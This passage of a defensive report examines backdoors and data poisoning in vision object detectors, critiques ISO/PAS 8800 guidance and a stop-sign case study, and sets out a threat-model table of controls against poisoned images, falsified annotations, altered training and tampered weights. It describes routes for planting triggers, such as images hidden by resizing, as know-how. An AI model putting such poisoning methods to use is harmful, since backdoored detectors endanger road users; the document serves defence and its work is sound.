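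Some of the guidance is poorly suited to backdoors. It advises organisations to suspect an attack when performance changes abruptly, but a backdoor need not cause such a change. It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but clean images already outnumbered poisoned ones by about 700 to 1 in the main *TransCAB* experiment.

The guidance also has a gap on resizing, because it recommends saving and documenting resized images only when the change is not temporary. Training software often resizes images only in memory, so a team could follow this advice and still miss *TransCAB*'s hidden images.

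*Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) sets safety requirements for AI systems in road vehicles. Manufacturers must define a life cycle for their datasets, analyse how flaws in the data could cause unsafe behaviour, and link the data requirements to the safety requirements. The specification builds on existing standards for malfunctions and for systems that are unsafe even when they work as designed. ISO describes its scope as inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and does not mention deliberate sabotage. ISO lists the document as due for revision.

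*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies parts of the specification to a stop-sign detector. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads. Trained staff draw the boxes, and reviewers check a random sample. The developers start from weights previously used in an autonomous truck. The detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres and reach an mAP of at least 0.90.

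A backdoored detector could meet both targets if the test images did not include the trigger. The example tests damaged and partly hidden signs, but in general categories such as "minor" and "severe", not with particular stickers. It justifies reusing the truck's weights on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar, but does not consider whether someone might have tampered with the weights. However, it requires people who did not take part in development to create the final test set. This would help against a dishonest supplier because the training and test annotations would be less likely to contain the same falsifications.

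### A minimum threat model

A team does not have to treat every supplier as hostile, but it should be able to say what would happen if one were. The assumptions below cover the routes for which there is experimental evidence or a clear mechanism:

| Assume that | Control |
|---|---|
| A supplier may stage or alter some images | Record who took each image, where, when and with which camera. Look for objects that are common in one supplier's images and rare elsewhere. |
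| An annotation company may falsify every example of one arrangement | Divide the images at random between two companies and give some images to both, without telling them which. |
| Images may change after review | Store hashes from the time of collection, and review a sample exactly as it enters the network. |
| A labelling model may leave out certain objects | Have people annotate a random sample without seeing the model's boxes. |
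| The test set may contain the same falsifications | Annotate it in-house or use a company that had no part in the training data. |
| An outside trainer may change the loss | Train in-house, or keep the filmed tests secret from the trainer. |
| Downloaded weights or tuning values may contain a backdoor | Record their origin, scan them where possible, and repeat the filmed tests after retraining. |
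| Someone will bring the trigger to the camera | Film tests with unusual objects before the detector goes into service. |

Having two companies annotate the same images is particularly useful against annotation-only poisoning. If both annotated a random tenth of COCO and one falsified the annotation of every person under an umbrella, they would disagree on about 178 images, all showing a person under an umbrella. A third annotator could then settle which company was at fault.

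Filmed tests can reveal only triggers that someone thinks to try. The trigger usually appears in the training data, so testers should start with objects that are unusually common in one supplier's images or that appear repeatedly near annotation errors. They should also test uniforms, vehicle markings, stickers and common arrangements such as a person under an umbrella. Each scene should be filmed with and without the object, and someone who knows nothing about the suspected trigger should annotate the footage.

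Testing many objects briefly is better than testing a few at length. If a trigger works in 90% of short clips, one clip has a 10% chance of missing it, and two independent clips have a 1% chance of both missing it. A team with time for 200 clips could therefore film 100 objects twice each, once close to the camera and once at the greatest distance the detector has to cover. Triggers that work only from certain distances or angles would need more clips.
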